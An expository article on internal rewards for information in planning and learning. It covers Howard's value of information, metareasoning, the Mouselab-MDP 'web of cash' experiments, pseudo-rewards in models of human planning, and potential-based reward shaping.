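# Internal rewards for useful information in planning, learning and human information seeking

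## What it means to reward an agent for information

Some theories of learning and decision-making describe an agent that rewards itself for finding things out. The agent may be a person planning a route, an animal looking for food or a computer program learning a game. The task or environment provides an external reward, such as money, food or points, and the agent adds an internal reward that it computes for itself when it gains information. Cognitive scientists use internal rewards for information to model curiosity and how people learn to plan. Computer scientists use them to make programs explore unfamiliar surroundings and, more recently, to train language models.

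Information already helps an agent earn external reward. A shopper who cares only about money has a reason to compare prices without being paid extra to do so. A separate reward for information would therefore be redundant for an agent with unlimited computing power. Real agents have limits, and most of the subject concerns what an internal reward can do for them.

### States, actions and returns

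The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about its situation that is relevant to what can happen next. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with later rewards counted less, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

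If the environment is small and the agent knows how it works, the agent can calculate the best policy. Otherwise it has to learn by trial and error. One common method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after each attempt:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the agent received plus its estimate of future reward, minus what it had predicted. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable when a good return followed it. Both kinds of method learn slowly when reward is rare or arrives long after the action that led to it.

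### Beliefs, entropy and the value of information

Often the agent cannot observe the whole state. A card player, for example, cannot see the other players' hands, but can assign probabilities to them and revise those probabilities as each card is played. The agent's belief state is a summary of what it currently considers likely, given everything it has observed or worked out.

The usual measure of uncertainty in a belief state is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

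$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits, or in nats with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The information gain from an observation is usually the amount by which it lowers the entropy.

Entropy depends on probabilities alone, so it takes no account of what is at stake. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, made this objection in 1966 in "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If losing all your assets on the stock market is as probable as eating whale steak for supper, he pointed out, Shannon's measure assigns both events the same information. Howard's alternative was to ask how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after the information arrives:

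$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where $U(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ and $o$ is the observation.

A small example makes the formula concrete. An agent may keep one of two closed boxes. Box A holds 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and box B holds 8 or 4, also with equal probability. On average A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, so without further information the agent takes B and expects 6. Now let it look inside A first. Half the time it finds 10 and keeps A; half the time it finds nothing and takes B, which is still worth 6 on average. Its expected payoff rises to 8, so the look is worth 2. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

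| The agent looks into | Expected payoff | Value of information | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither box | 6 | 0 | 0 bits |
| box A | 8 | 2 | 1 bit |
| box B | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| both boxes | 8 | 2 | 2 bits |

Each look removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, but looking into A is worth four times as much as looking into B. If each look reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should look into A and leave B shut. Once it has seen inside A, learning what B holds cannot improve its choice, because A is better if it holds 10 and B is better if A is empty, whatever B holds. Information that cannot improve any later decision or payoff is non-instrumental.

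Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With the uncertainties he assumed, the best bid brought an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs in advance would add 1/96, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, whereas with the boxes the joint value is less than the sum. From these figures Howard also drew the practical rule that no real study or experiment on a question can be worth more than perfect information about it.

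By this definition, free information never has a negative value on average, because the agent can always ignore it and choose as before. In a 1967 follow-up paper, however, Howard calculated that learning its own costs would leave the company worse off with probability 7/32, even though it would gain on average.

### Three things a "reward for information" can mean

Writers on the subject use similar words, and sometimes similar formulas, for rewards that do quite different jobs.

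One use of an internal reward is to speed up the learning of behaviour that the task already favours. Suppose a program learns the box game by trial and error, without the arithmetic above. Looking into A costs 1 immediately, but the benefit comes only at the end of the round, mixed with the effects of luck, so the program may need many rounds to discover that looking is worthwhile. An internal reward at the moment of looking gives it earlier feedback. *Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2021) built a learning signal of this kind into models of human planning. After each planning operation, a mental step such as estimating the worth of one possible future state, the model receives a pseudo-reward equal to the resulting improvement in its plan. In the box game this would be 4 when A turns out to hold 10, because the agent switches from a box worth 6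 to a box worth 10, and 0 when A is empty. The average is 2, the value of the look. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022), by the same three researchers, explains that a brain might generate such signals because external rewards are scarce when learning how to think. When looking costs 1, the task already favours it, so the signal could stop once the program has learned to look, without making its behaviour any worse.

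An agent in an unknown environment can settle on the best option it has found so far and never discover a better one. An exploration bonus leads it to give up some immediate external reward to try options that look worse on current evidence. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) computes the bonus from the agent's remaining uncertainty about its environment, so the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

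A reward can also come to work this way without being designed to. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce internal rewards for simulated agents, and judged it only by the external reward the agents collected over their lifetimes. In one test, each agent's lifetime consisted of 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The trained network rewarded visits to new locations until the agent found the goal, then rewarded going straight there. New agents learned faster with these rewards than with external reward alone or with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. However, the network had already been trained over many lifetimes in worlds of the same type, an advantage the standard bonus lacked.

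The remaining sense is a lasting preference for knowing. An agent with this preference looks into A, finds 10, and still pays to see what is in B. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people engage in it "for its own sake" (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). Information is one of this agent's goals, so looking into B is not a mistake by its own standards, and no amount of experience with the boxes will end the habit.

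An observer can rarely tell from a single round which kind of agent is playing. An agent with an exploration bonus might also open B after A when it is new to the game, to learn what such boxes tend to hold. By the hundredth round it would have stopped, while the agent that values knowledge for its own sake would still be paying to open B.

A reward formula alone does not settle whether an agent seeks information as a means or as an end. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions, and added a term to the external reward for the change in the predictor's reliability. This term acts as an exploration bonus if the agent has a task, but if there is no external reward, improving the predictor is the agent's entire goal. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, compared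 internal and external rewards from an evolutionary standpoint and concluded that they lie on a continuum with no firm boundary.

### Why an ideal planner needs none of them

A planner with unlimited computation and accurate probabilities can treat its belief states as the states of the problem and looking as one more action. If looking into A reduces the return by 1 and leads with equal probability to a belief state worth 10 or one worth 6, its expected return is 8 − 1 = 7. Taking B without looking gives 6, so the planner looks. It needs only external reward to do this, because the expected return already includes the value of the information.

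The same scheme covers unknown environments. If the planner starts with a probability for each way the environment might work, the value it estimates for an untried action includes the value of everything it could later do with the result. In principle, this kind of planning resolves the conflict between exploring and exploiting, but Sorg and colleagues note that the full calculation is intractable and offer their bonus as a substitute that needs less computation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 survey, describes similar bonuses with guarantees that compare them to this ideal planner.

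An ideal planner that also received an internal reward for information would count the information's value twice. Suppose the penalty for looking into A rises to 3. Looking then yields 8 − 3 = 5 on average, less than the 6 from taking B, so the planner should not look. An internal reward of 2, the true value of looking before the penalty, raises the total for looking to 7, so the planner looks and loses an average of 1 per round in external reward. A trial-and-error learner that maximised the same total would learn the same bad habit, so even a learning signal has to be designed carefully if it is to speed up learning without changing the best behaviour. If the agent really has a lasting preference for knowing, however, the pleasure of knowing is part of its return, and a perfect planner would pursue it along with everything else.

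In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how the benefit of internal reward depends on an agent's limits. A simulated bird searched a small grid of three dead-end corridors for worms. The external reward counted worms eaten, and the internal reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location. A bird never had to look more than eight steps ahead to plan a path to food. No internal reward could improve on the external one for birds that could plan at least that far. Internal reward helped birds that planned fewer steps ahead a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

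In a second version, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it had no record of which corridors it had searched.

| Agent in the second version | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| External reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks its beliefs | 0.1153 |

With external reward alone, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. With the internal reward, it achieved about two thirds of what the belief-tracking planner did, even though it had no better model of where the food was. Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by trying many candidates in the same simulated worlds, so the experiment shows that a helpful internal reward exists for a limited agent. How an agent could find such a reward without that search is a harder problem.

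### Where the ideas come from

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces how Howard's theory was extended from gathering information to choosing calculations. In 1968 James Matheson applied it to choosing which calculations to carry out, and in the same year I. J. Good independently proposed a similar method for deciding which lines of play a chess program should examine. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the approach into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, and by 1991 had used it to control an Othello program's search. Their central quantity, the value of computation, is the expected improvement in a decision from doing a calculation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the calculations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the formal definition.

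Work on curiosity in machines started separately. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first curious program to 1990. It earned internal reward in proportion to its prediction errors, which would have kept it observing anything random, and in 1991 he switched to rewarding expected improvement in its predictions. In their models of how people learn to plan, He, Jain and Lieder combined the two lines of work by adding "metacognitive rewards for generating valuable information". A later study, *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025), found that such rewards help the models discover good planning strategies, though people still did better.

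## Planning as a series of choices about what to work out

Someone planning a road trip has to decide which stop to think about first, what to consider next based on the answer, and when to stop planning and drive. Because planning is itself a sequence of choices, it can be described in terms of states, actions and rewards, just as the trip can. Researchers call the problem of choosing the next planning operation, or of stopping to act, the metalevel decision problem.

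### The parts of the problem

Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, write the problem as a list of four parts:

$$M_{\text{meta}} = (\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{A}, T, r_{\text{meta}})$$

The game with two closed boxes, in which A holds 10 or nothing and B holds 8 or 4, has all of them. $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of belief states. For each box, the agent either has not looked inside or has seen one of the two possible contents, which makes nine belief states. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the planning operations, here looking into box A and looking into box B, plus a special action $\bot$ that ends planning and carries out the plan that currently looks best. $T$ gives the probability that an operation turns one belief state into another. Looking into box A leads to "A holds 10" or "A is empty" with equal probability. The operation changes the agent's beliefs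 but not what is in the boxes.

The last part is the reward:

$$r_{\text{meta}}(b,c) = -\lambda, \qquad r_{\text{meta}}(b,\bot) = \max_{p}\, \mathbb{E}[R(p) \mid b]$$

Each planning operation $c$ gives a reward of $-\lambda$. Stopping in belief state $b$ gives the expected external reward $R(p)$ of the best available plan $p$, rather than the actual return the agent later receives. *Learning to select computations* explains that the expected and actual returns have the same average as long as the agent's beliefs are unbiased, and that the expected return varies less.

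Hay and colleagues proved that the total value of any planning method equals the expected quality of its final plan minus $\lambda$ times the expected number of operations. The best planner by this measure may well return a mediocre plan if improving it would take too many operations.

The standard version assumes that the planner already knows how its surroundings work, including where each move leads and how probable each reward is. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends the problem to agents that lack this knowledge. It adds a separate "planning-belief" that records how far the agent has got in its planning, and planning operations change only this belief.

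### What one more step of thinking is worth

Russell and Wefald's value of computation, from *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), has a short formula in these terms. For operation $c$ in belief state $b$ it is

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = Q^*(b,c) - Q^*(b,\bot)$$

where $Q^*(b,c)$ is the expected total reward from doing $c$ and then making every later choice in the best possible way, and $Q^*(b,\bot)$ is the reward for stopping immediately. The best planner always picks the operation with the highest value, and stops when no operation has a positive one. In the box game, with a price of 1 per look, looking into A is worth 7 − 6 = 1.

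To find $Q^*$ the planner has to consider everything it might think about afterwards. A common shortcut is to pretend that the next operation will be the last:

$$\text{VOC}_1(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[r_{\text{meta}}(b',\bot)\big] - r_{\text{meta}}(b,\bot) - \lambda$$

Here $b'$ is the belief state after the operation, so the formula is Howard's value of information minus the penalty for getting it. For looking into A, it gives 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, which is correct.

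The shortcut goes wrong when operations are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 11 or a path with two hidden rewards, each +10 or −10 with equal probability. Each look at a hidden reward subtracts 1 from the agent's total. One look can raise the path's expected value to at most 10, which is still below 11, so the shortcut gives the look a value of −1 and the agent takes the 11. A better planner looks once, takes the 11 if it sees −10, and looks again if it sees +10. A quarter of the time it finds that the path is worth 20, which is 9 more than the guaranteed reward, so its average gain is 2.25. It looks 1.5 times on average, so the first look is worth 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75.

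Hay and colleagues showed that whenever the shortcut recommends further thought, the best planner would also continue, so its only mistakes about when to stop are stopping too early. *Learning to select computations* adds that the shortcut is exact if each further operation brings a smaller improvement than the one before. For other cases, it proposes a weighted blend of the one-step value and the value of perfect information, with weights that a program tunes by practice. The test was to predict one of two outcomes after choosing how many noisy hints to buy, up to 29. The blend came within about 5% of the best possible score at every price, and beat the one-step rule by 20% on average at prices where buying more than one hint was worthwhile.

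Hay and colleagues also show that the best planner's average number of operations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each operation. If perfect information would improve a decision by 10 and each operation carries a penalty of 1, the best planner will average at most ten operations. On a particular occasion it may perform many more, because the evidence can keep cancelling out.

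Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at only one site. The first site has gold worth 5 with probability 1/8, the second has silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and the third has copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. Not digging is worth 1. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. Testing for silver takes 3 units, and testing for gold or copper takes 2 each. Its best policy is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't.

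Three sites are easy to work through by hand, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved that with many sites, even identifying the best first test is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved every such problem quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The result holds even if each option allows at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. A brain that plans well therefore probably relies on approximations, and researchers have asked how it finds good ones.

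### A planning task that researchers can watch

People plan silently, which makes their planning operations hard to study. Researchers who studied how people choose between apartments met the same difficulty in the 1970s. The method that grew out of their work, Mouselab, hides each apartment's rent, size and location until the participant clicks to reveal it. Mouselab-MDP applies the idea to planning. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for a problem made up of states, actions and rewards.)

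Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, describe the usual version. The participant sees a "web of cash" with a spider at its centre. The spider can go left, up or right, must take its second step in the same direction, and then turns left or right on its third. This gives six possible three-step paths through twelve locations, or nodes. Every node holds a gain or a loss, which the participant cannot see at first.

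Clicking on a node reveals its amount for a fee of $1 in game money. The spider collects the amount only by moving to the node, whether or not the participant clicked on it. Participants may click on as many nodes as they like, or none, before moving the spider with the arrow keys. The score for a round is the sum of the amounts along the chosen path minus the fees, and participants earn a real-money bonus in proportion to it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each participant played 35 rounds at 0.2 cents per point. Callaway and colleagues made participants spend at least seven seconds on each round so that nobody could gain time by rushing.

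Each part of the metalevel decision problem can be observed in this task. The visible amounts make up the belief state, a click is a planning operation with $\lambda = 1$, and the first arrow-key press is the decision to stop planning and act. Each of the twelve nodes is either hidden or shows one of four amounts, which gives $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, belief states. This is few enough that Callaway and colleagues could calculate $Q^*$ exactly by working backwards from the end of planning, so researchers can compare each click with the best one available.

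### Three webs and the strategies they favour

He and colleagues used three versions of the web, which differ only in where the large amounts can appear. Each table cell stands for four equally likely amounts, two gains and two losses of the same sizes.

| Spread of amounts | Nodes next to the spider | Middle nodes | End nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
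| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, match each web with a strategy. Long-term planning, which examines the farthest nodes, suits the increasing web. Examining the immediate nodes suits the decreasing web. Best-first search, which starts with the near and middle nodes and then follows the paths that look most promising, suits the constant web.

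The one-step value of computation explains most of this. The amounts at each node average zero, so every path is worth zero on average before the first click. In the increasing web, a first click on an end node finds 48 a quarter of the time and 24 another quarter, and if it finds a loss, the spider can take another path. The click is therefore worth (48 + 24)/4 = 18 before the fee, while a first click next to the spider is worth only 1.5. Once a participant has found a 48, there is little left to learn, because the other two steps can add or subtract at most 12. A path that ends in 48 brings at least 36, which is the most that a path ending in 24 can bring. It therefore makes sense to plan backwards from the destination, a strategy that Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call counter-intuitive in *How do people learn how to plan?*. In the decreasing web the figures are reversed, so only the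 three nodes next to the spider are worth much attention.

In the constant web, the one-step value is 3.75 for every node, so it doesn't favour any starting node. The full value of computation favours starting near the centre. A node on the first or second step belongs to two paths, while an end node belongs to only one, so clicking the former leaves the planner in a better position for its later clicks.

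### How close people come to the best strategy

Callaway and colleagues proposed that people's planning is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. In their first experiment, 51 people each played 30 rounds on the constant web. The researchers compared the clicks with the exact best strategy and with several classical ones, including depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which examines all the nearest nodes first. The best strategy predicted the clicks better than any of the others. But it beat random clicking by only 11.5% on a standard measure of fit, partly because many clicks on a symmetrical web are interchangeable.

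The participants scored 6.54 points per round, about 70% of the best strategy's 9.33. Almost all of the shortfall came from planning, since in 98.6% of rounds they chose the best path given what they had uncovered. About 45% of their planning choices differed from the best one. Most of these errors were clicks on a different node from the one the best strategy would have chosen, while 28.3% were stopping too early and 6.3% were stopping too late.

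A second experiment compared the increasing and decreasing webs.

| | Increasing web | Decreasing web |
|---|---|---|
| First clicks on an end node | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| First clicks on a node next to the spider | 4.1% | 99.7% |
| Average score per round | 31.3 | 25.1 |

Both scores were about 80% of what the best strategy achieves. None of the classical search strategies could reproduce the backward planning on the increasing web. However, the instructions told participants where the large amounts would be, and everyone first played ten practice rounds with all the amounts visible. The result shows that people choose a suitable strategy when they know the structure of the task, but it provides little evidence about how they would discover one.

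*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of metacognition to language models, reviews later tests of the account by Callaway's group. People again adapted their planning to the environment in broad agreement with the theory. They also tended to examine nodes in the order in which they would reach them, even when another order would have worked equally well. The review lists several limits. The webs were small, and moves always had the intended effect, whereas in a less predictable world it can be wasteful to plan far ahead before taking a step. The theory also specifies what good planning would be without explaining how a mind manages it. Callaway and colleagues had acknowledged a related gap in their first paper, which doesn't count the effort the best strategy would need to work out which operation is best.

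### Is clicking a form of thinking?

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* treats clicks as "a proxy for the cognitive operations" behind a decision, and *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) assumes that participants click on a node because they are considering it in their planning. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Uncovered amounts stay on the screen, so participants do not have to remember them. A click returns an exact number, whereas someone imagining a holiday gets a vague impression. Each click carries a fee, and the effort of moving a mouse has little in common with the effort of concentrating. Jain, Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that observing people this way might disrupt their normal decision-making.

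Callaway and colleagues reply that the alternatives reveal less about planning. The spider has only six routes, but a participant could open the twelve nodes in any of 479 million orders, so the final choice reveals very little about the planning behind it. People's own accounts of how they planned can be incomplete or wrong. Callaway and colleagues call the task a dramatic simplification that still keeps the core structure of planning.

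The preference for examining nodes in travelling order is some evidence that they are right. On the constant web, the best strategy favours neither the first step nor the second, yet participants preferred to inspect the first step 72.6% of the time and the second 10.0%. Nothing in the task encourages this. A natural explanation is that people bring the habit from ordinary planning, where they often have to imagine one step before they know what the next might be.

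The task therefore provides reasonable evidence about what people choose to examine and when they stop, but weaker evidence about how much mental effort planning takes or how memory contributes to it. If people turn out to reward themselves for informative clicks, the finding might apply to looking things up but not show whether silent thought works the same way.

### Why the problem is hard to learn

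A person who has never seen the web must learn from experience which clicks are worth making. Suppose a newcomer to the increasing web clicks next to the spider and finds 2, clicks on an end node and finds −24, clicks on an end node in another direction and finds 48, and then sends the spider there. The metalevel reward is −1 for each click, including the one that found the 48, and 48 for sending the spider. A learner who considered only immediate rewards would conclude that clicking is always a bad idea.

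As in the box game, the benefit comes late and is mixed with the effects of luck. In the web, the 48 also doesn't show which of the earlier clicks helped produce it. Longer planning spreads the final payoff over even more operations.

Programs that learn which computations to run face the same shortage. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay studied a program for the board game Hex that chooses its moves by simulating possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning to teach it which simulation to run next. Hay devised additional "shaping rewards" for its computations, and the program learned to outperform the standard hand-written rule when it could run only a few simulations.

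The pseudo-reward would be the brain's version of this remedy. He and Lieder's reasons to expect one are that external reward is scarce and that reward prediction errors are central to learning in general. With a pseudo-reward, the newcomer would feel the benefit of the third click as soon as the 48 appeared.

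## How a planning step earns an internal reward

The pseudo-reward compares an agent's plan after a planning operation with the plan it would have carried out by stopping just before. Suppose operation $c$ takes the agent from belief state $b_t$ to belief state $b_{t+1}$. He and colleagues define the pseudo-reward as

$$PR(b_t, c, b_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\pi_{b_{t+1}}} \mid b_{t+1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\pi_{b_t}} \mid b_{t+1}\big]$$

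where $\pi_b$ is the path that looks best in belief state $b$, and $R_{\pi_b}$ is the sum of the external rewards along it. Both terms use the new beliefs, so the agent judges its old plan by what it has just found out. The difference is what it could expect to lose by sticking with the old plan.

### A fork with two routes

Suppose the spider can go left or right, and each route ends in one hidden amount, which is −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability. Both routes are worth 0 on average, and the spider goes left by default. A single click can have eight outcomes.

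| The click reveals | Best route is now worth | Left route is now worth | Pseudo-reward | Change in the plan's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on the right | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 24 on the right | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| −24 on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −48 on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 on the left | 48 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 24 on the left | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| −24 on the left | 0 | −24 | 24 | 0 |
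| −48 on the left | 0 | −48 | 48 | 0 |

Good news about the left route earns nothing, because the spider was going that way anyway, but bad news about it earns a reward, because it lets the spider avoid a loss. A click on either side earns (48 + 24)/4 = 18 on average.

The last column gives a simpler measure, the rise in the expected value of the agent's plan. For clicks on the left, it differs from the pseudo-reward in every case, but the two averages are the same. The plan's expected value can fall, although the pseudo-reward is never negative, because the new best path is at least as good as the old one under the new beliefs. If the spider has seen −24 on the right and then finds −48 on the left, the expected value of its best plan drops from 0 to −24, but it still gets a pseudo-reward of 24 for switching to the right.

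The value of a second click depends on what the first one reveals. After finding 24 on the right, the spider plans to go right, and only a 48 on the left would make it switch. That happens a quarter of the time and improves the plan by 24, so the second click earns 6 on average. It also earns 6 after −24 on the right, when the spider plans to go left and only a −48 there would make it switch. After 48 or −48 it earns nothing, because no amount on the left could improve the choice.

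These averages equal the one-step value of computation before the fee, so the pseudo-reward also misses the value of a step that helps only by making later steps useful. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed 11 and a path with two hidden amounts of 10 or −10, the first look never earns a pseudo-reward. If both looks find a 10, the second one earns 9. The learning rule therefore has to credit the first look for making the second worthwhile.

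The averages also depend on accurate beliefs. If the spider wrongly expected hidden amounts to average 10, a click on the left would earn 23 on average and a click on the right 13. A newcomer who does not know what the web holds may therefore receive a distorted signal.

### Adjusting the planning strategy directly

To learn from the pseudo-reward, an agent needs a rule for changing how it plans. He and colleagues describe a planning strategy with 52 features of the possible operations. They include how uncertain a node's amount is, whether the node lies on the path that currently looks best, and whether the participant has already found a gain. The model chooses operation $c$ in belief state $b$ with probability

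$$\pi_\theta(c \mid b) = \frac{\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \theta_k f_k(b,c)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \theta_k f_k(b,c')\big)}$$

where $f_k$ is the value of a feature, $\theta_k$ is its weight, and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Learning to plan means changing the weights.

The REINFORCE model, named after a standard algorithm for adjusting a policy directly, changes them once at the end of each round:

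$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{O} \gamma^{t-1}\, r_{\text{meta}}(b_t,c_t)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c_t \mid b_t)$$

$O$ is the number of clicks plus one for the decision to stop. As before, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later operations less influence if it is below 1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen operation more probable. It depends on how that operation's features differ from the average across the available operations.

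On the increasing web, the amount at an end node has a standard deviation of about 38, compared with about 3 at a node next to the spider. If a click on an end node receives positive credit, the weight on uncertainty increases, which makes the model more likely to click on any end node, including ones it has never tried.

How much credit each operation receives is less clear. The published formula multiplies each operation by its own immediate reward, but He and Lieder describe the model as following the gradient of the whole return, which is the path's rewards minus the planning costs. The usual form of REINFORCE follows that gradient by crediting each operation with all the rewards from that point on. The table shows both versions for a round at the fork, with a fee of 1 and no discounting. The spider finds 24 on the left, then 48 on the right, and goes right.

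| Operation | Pseudo-reward | Own reward only, without → with pseudo-reward | All rewards from there on, without → with pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click left | 0 | −1 → −1 | 46 → 70 |
| Click right | 24 | −1 → 23 | 47 → 71 |
| Stop | 0 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 |

If a click gets credit only for its own reward, that credit can be positive only because of the pseudo-reward. If it also gets credit for all later rewards, the model can learn to click without the pseudo-reward, and the pseudo-reward adds to the credit. The second version is probably closer to the fitted models, because *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* describes the plain REINFORCE model as able to discover a new planning strategy.

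### Learning what each operation is worth

The Learned Value of Computation model estimates how much each operation is worth and chooses by those estimates. It uses the same features, in a weighted sum:

$$Q_{\text{meta}}(b,c) \approx \sum_{k} w_k f_k(b,c)$$

After each operation, the model adds the reward it has just received to its own prediction for the next operation. It uses this sum as the target for updating its weights by Bayesian linear regression, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights. To choose an operation, the model draws several sets of weights from this distribution, averages them, and picks the operation with the highest predicted value. Its choices vary more when the distribution is wide, and less as evidence narrows it. A later version also sometimes clicks at random.

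In this model, the pseudo-reward speeds up feedback. Suppose a beginner predicts 0 for everything, pays 1 to look right and finds 48. Without the pseudo-reward, the target for that click is −1. The model learns that stopping with a 48 in view is worth 48, but this raises the value of the earlier click only in later rounds. With the pseudo-reward, the target is immediately −1 + 48 = 47, which in this example equals the click's net gain.

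Once the model has learned that stopping with a 48 in view brings 48, the target for the same click becomes −1 + 48 + 48 = 95, which counts the 48 twice.

*Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* adds a weight to the pseudo-reward, so that the learning signal for each operation becomes

$$r_{\text{meta}}(b_t,c_t) + w\,PR(b_t,c_t,b_{t+1})$$

The researchers estimate the weight $w$ as a free parameter for each participant. At $w = 0$, the model learns from the metalevel reward alone. The 2021 and 2022 papers list no such weight among their free parameters, which amounts to setting it to 1.

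### When extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early experimenters ran into this problem. If an agent earned a bonus for entering some area and lost nothing by leaving, it could keep collecting the bonus by going in and out instead of doing its task.

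Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an agent that climbs from a potential of 0 to a potential of 10 earns 10, and it loses 10 on the way back. Going round in circles earns nothing. Ng and his co-authors proved that such rewards never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other kind of additional reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

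The guarantee needs care when a task ends, as a round of planning does. Grześ added up the extra rewards over a sequence of $N$ steps. Almost all the potentials cancel, leaving

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ is the return with shaping. The agent cannot affect the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions determine where it ends up, so the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can distort its choices.

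In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and another gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. With shaping, the agent receives $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1000\gamma$ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a sequence ends, so that the agent loses any potential it has built up on the last step.

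### Why the pseudo-reward leads to too much planning

He and colleagues cited the 1999 theorem when they added the pseudo-reward to their models. The derivation below uses only the definitions, not experimental results, to determine whether the theorem's guarantee covers the pseudo-reward.

Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best plan in belief state $b$. The first term of the pseudo-reward is then $V(b_{t+1})$. The second term is the value of the old plan after the news. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, good and bad news about any fixed plan balance out, so this term averages $V(b_t)$, and

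$$\mathbb{E}[PR \mid b_t, c] = \mathbb{E}[V(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t, c] - V(b_t)$$

On average, therefore, the pseudo-reward is a difference in potential, where the potential is the plan's expected value. Over a whole round the intermediate values cancel, so the pseudo-rewards add up on average to the expected value of the final plan minus that of the initial plan. At the fork, the total cannot average more than 21, the value of seeing both amounts, however often the agent clicks. The agent cannot collect more by repeating clicks, because clicking on a node that is already visible earns nothing.

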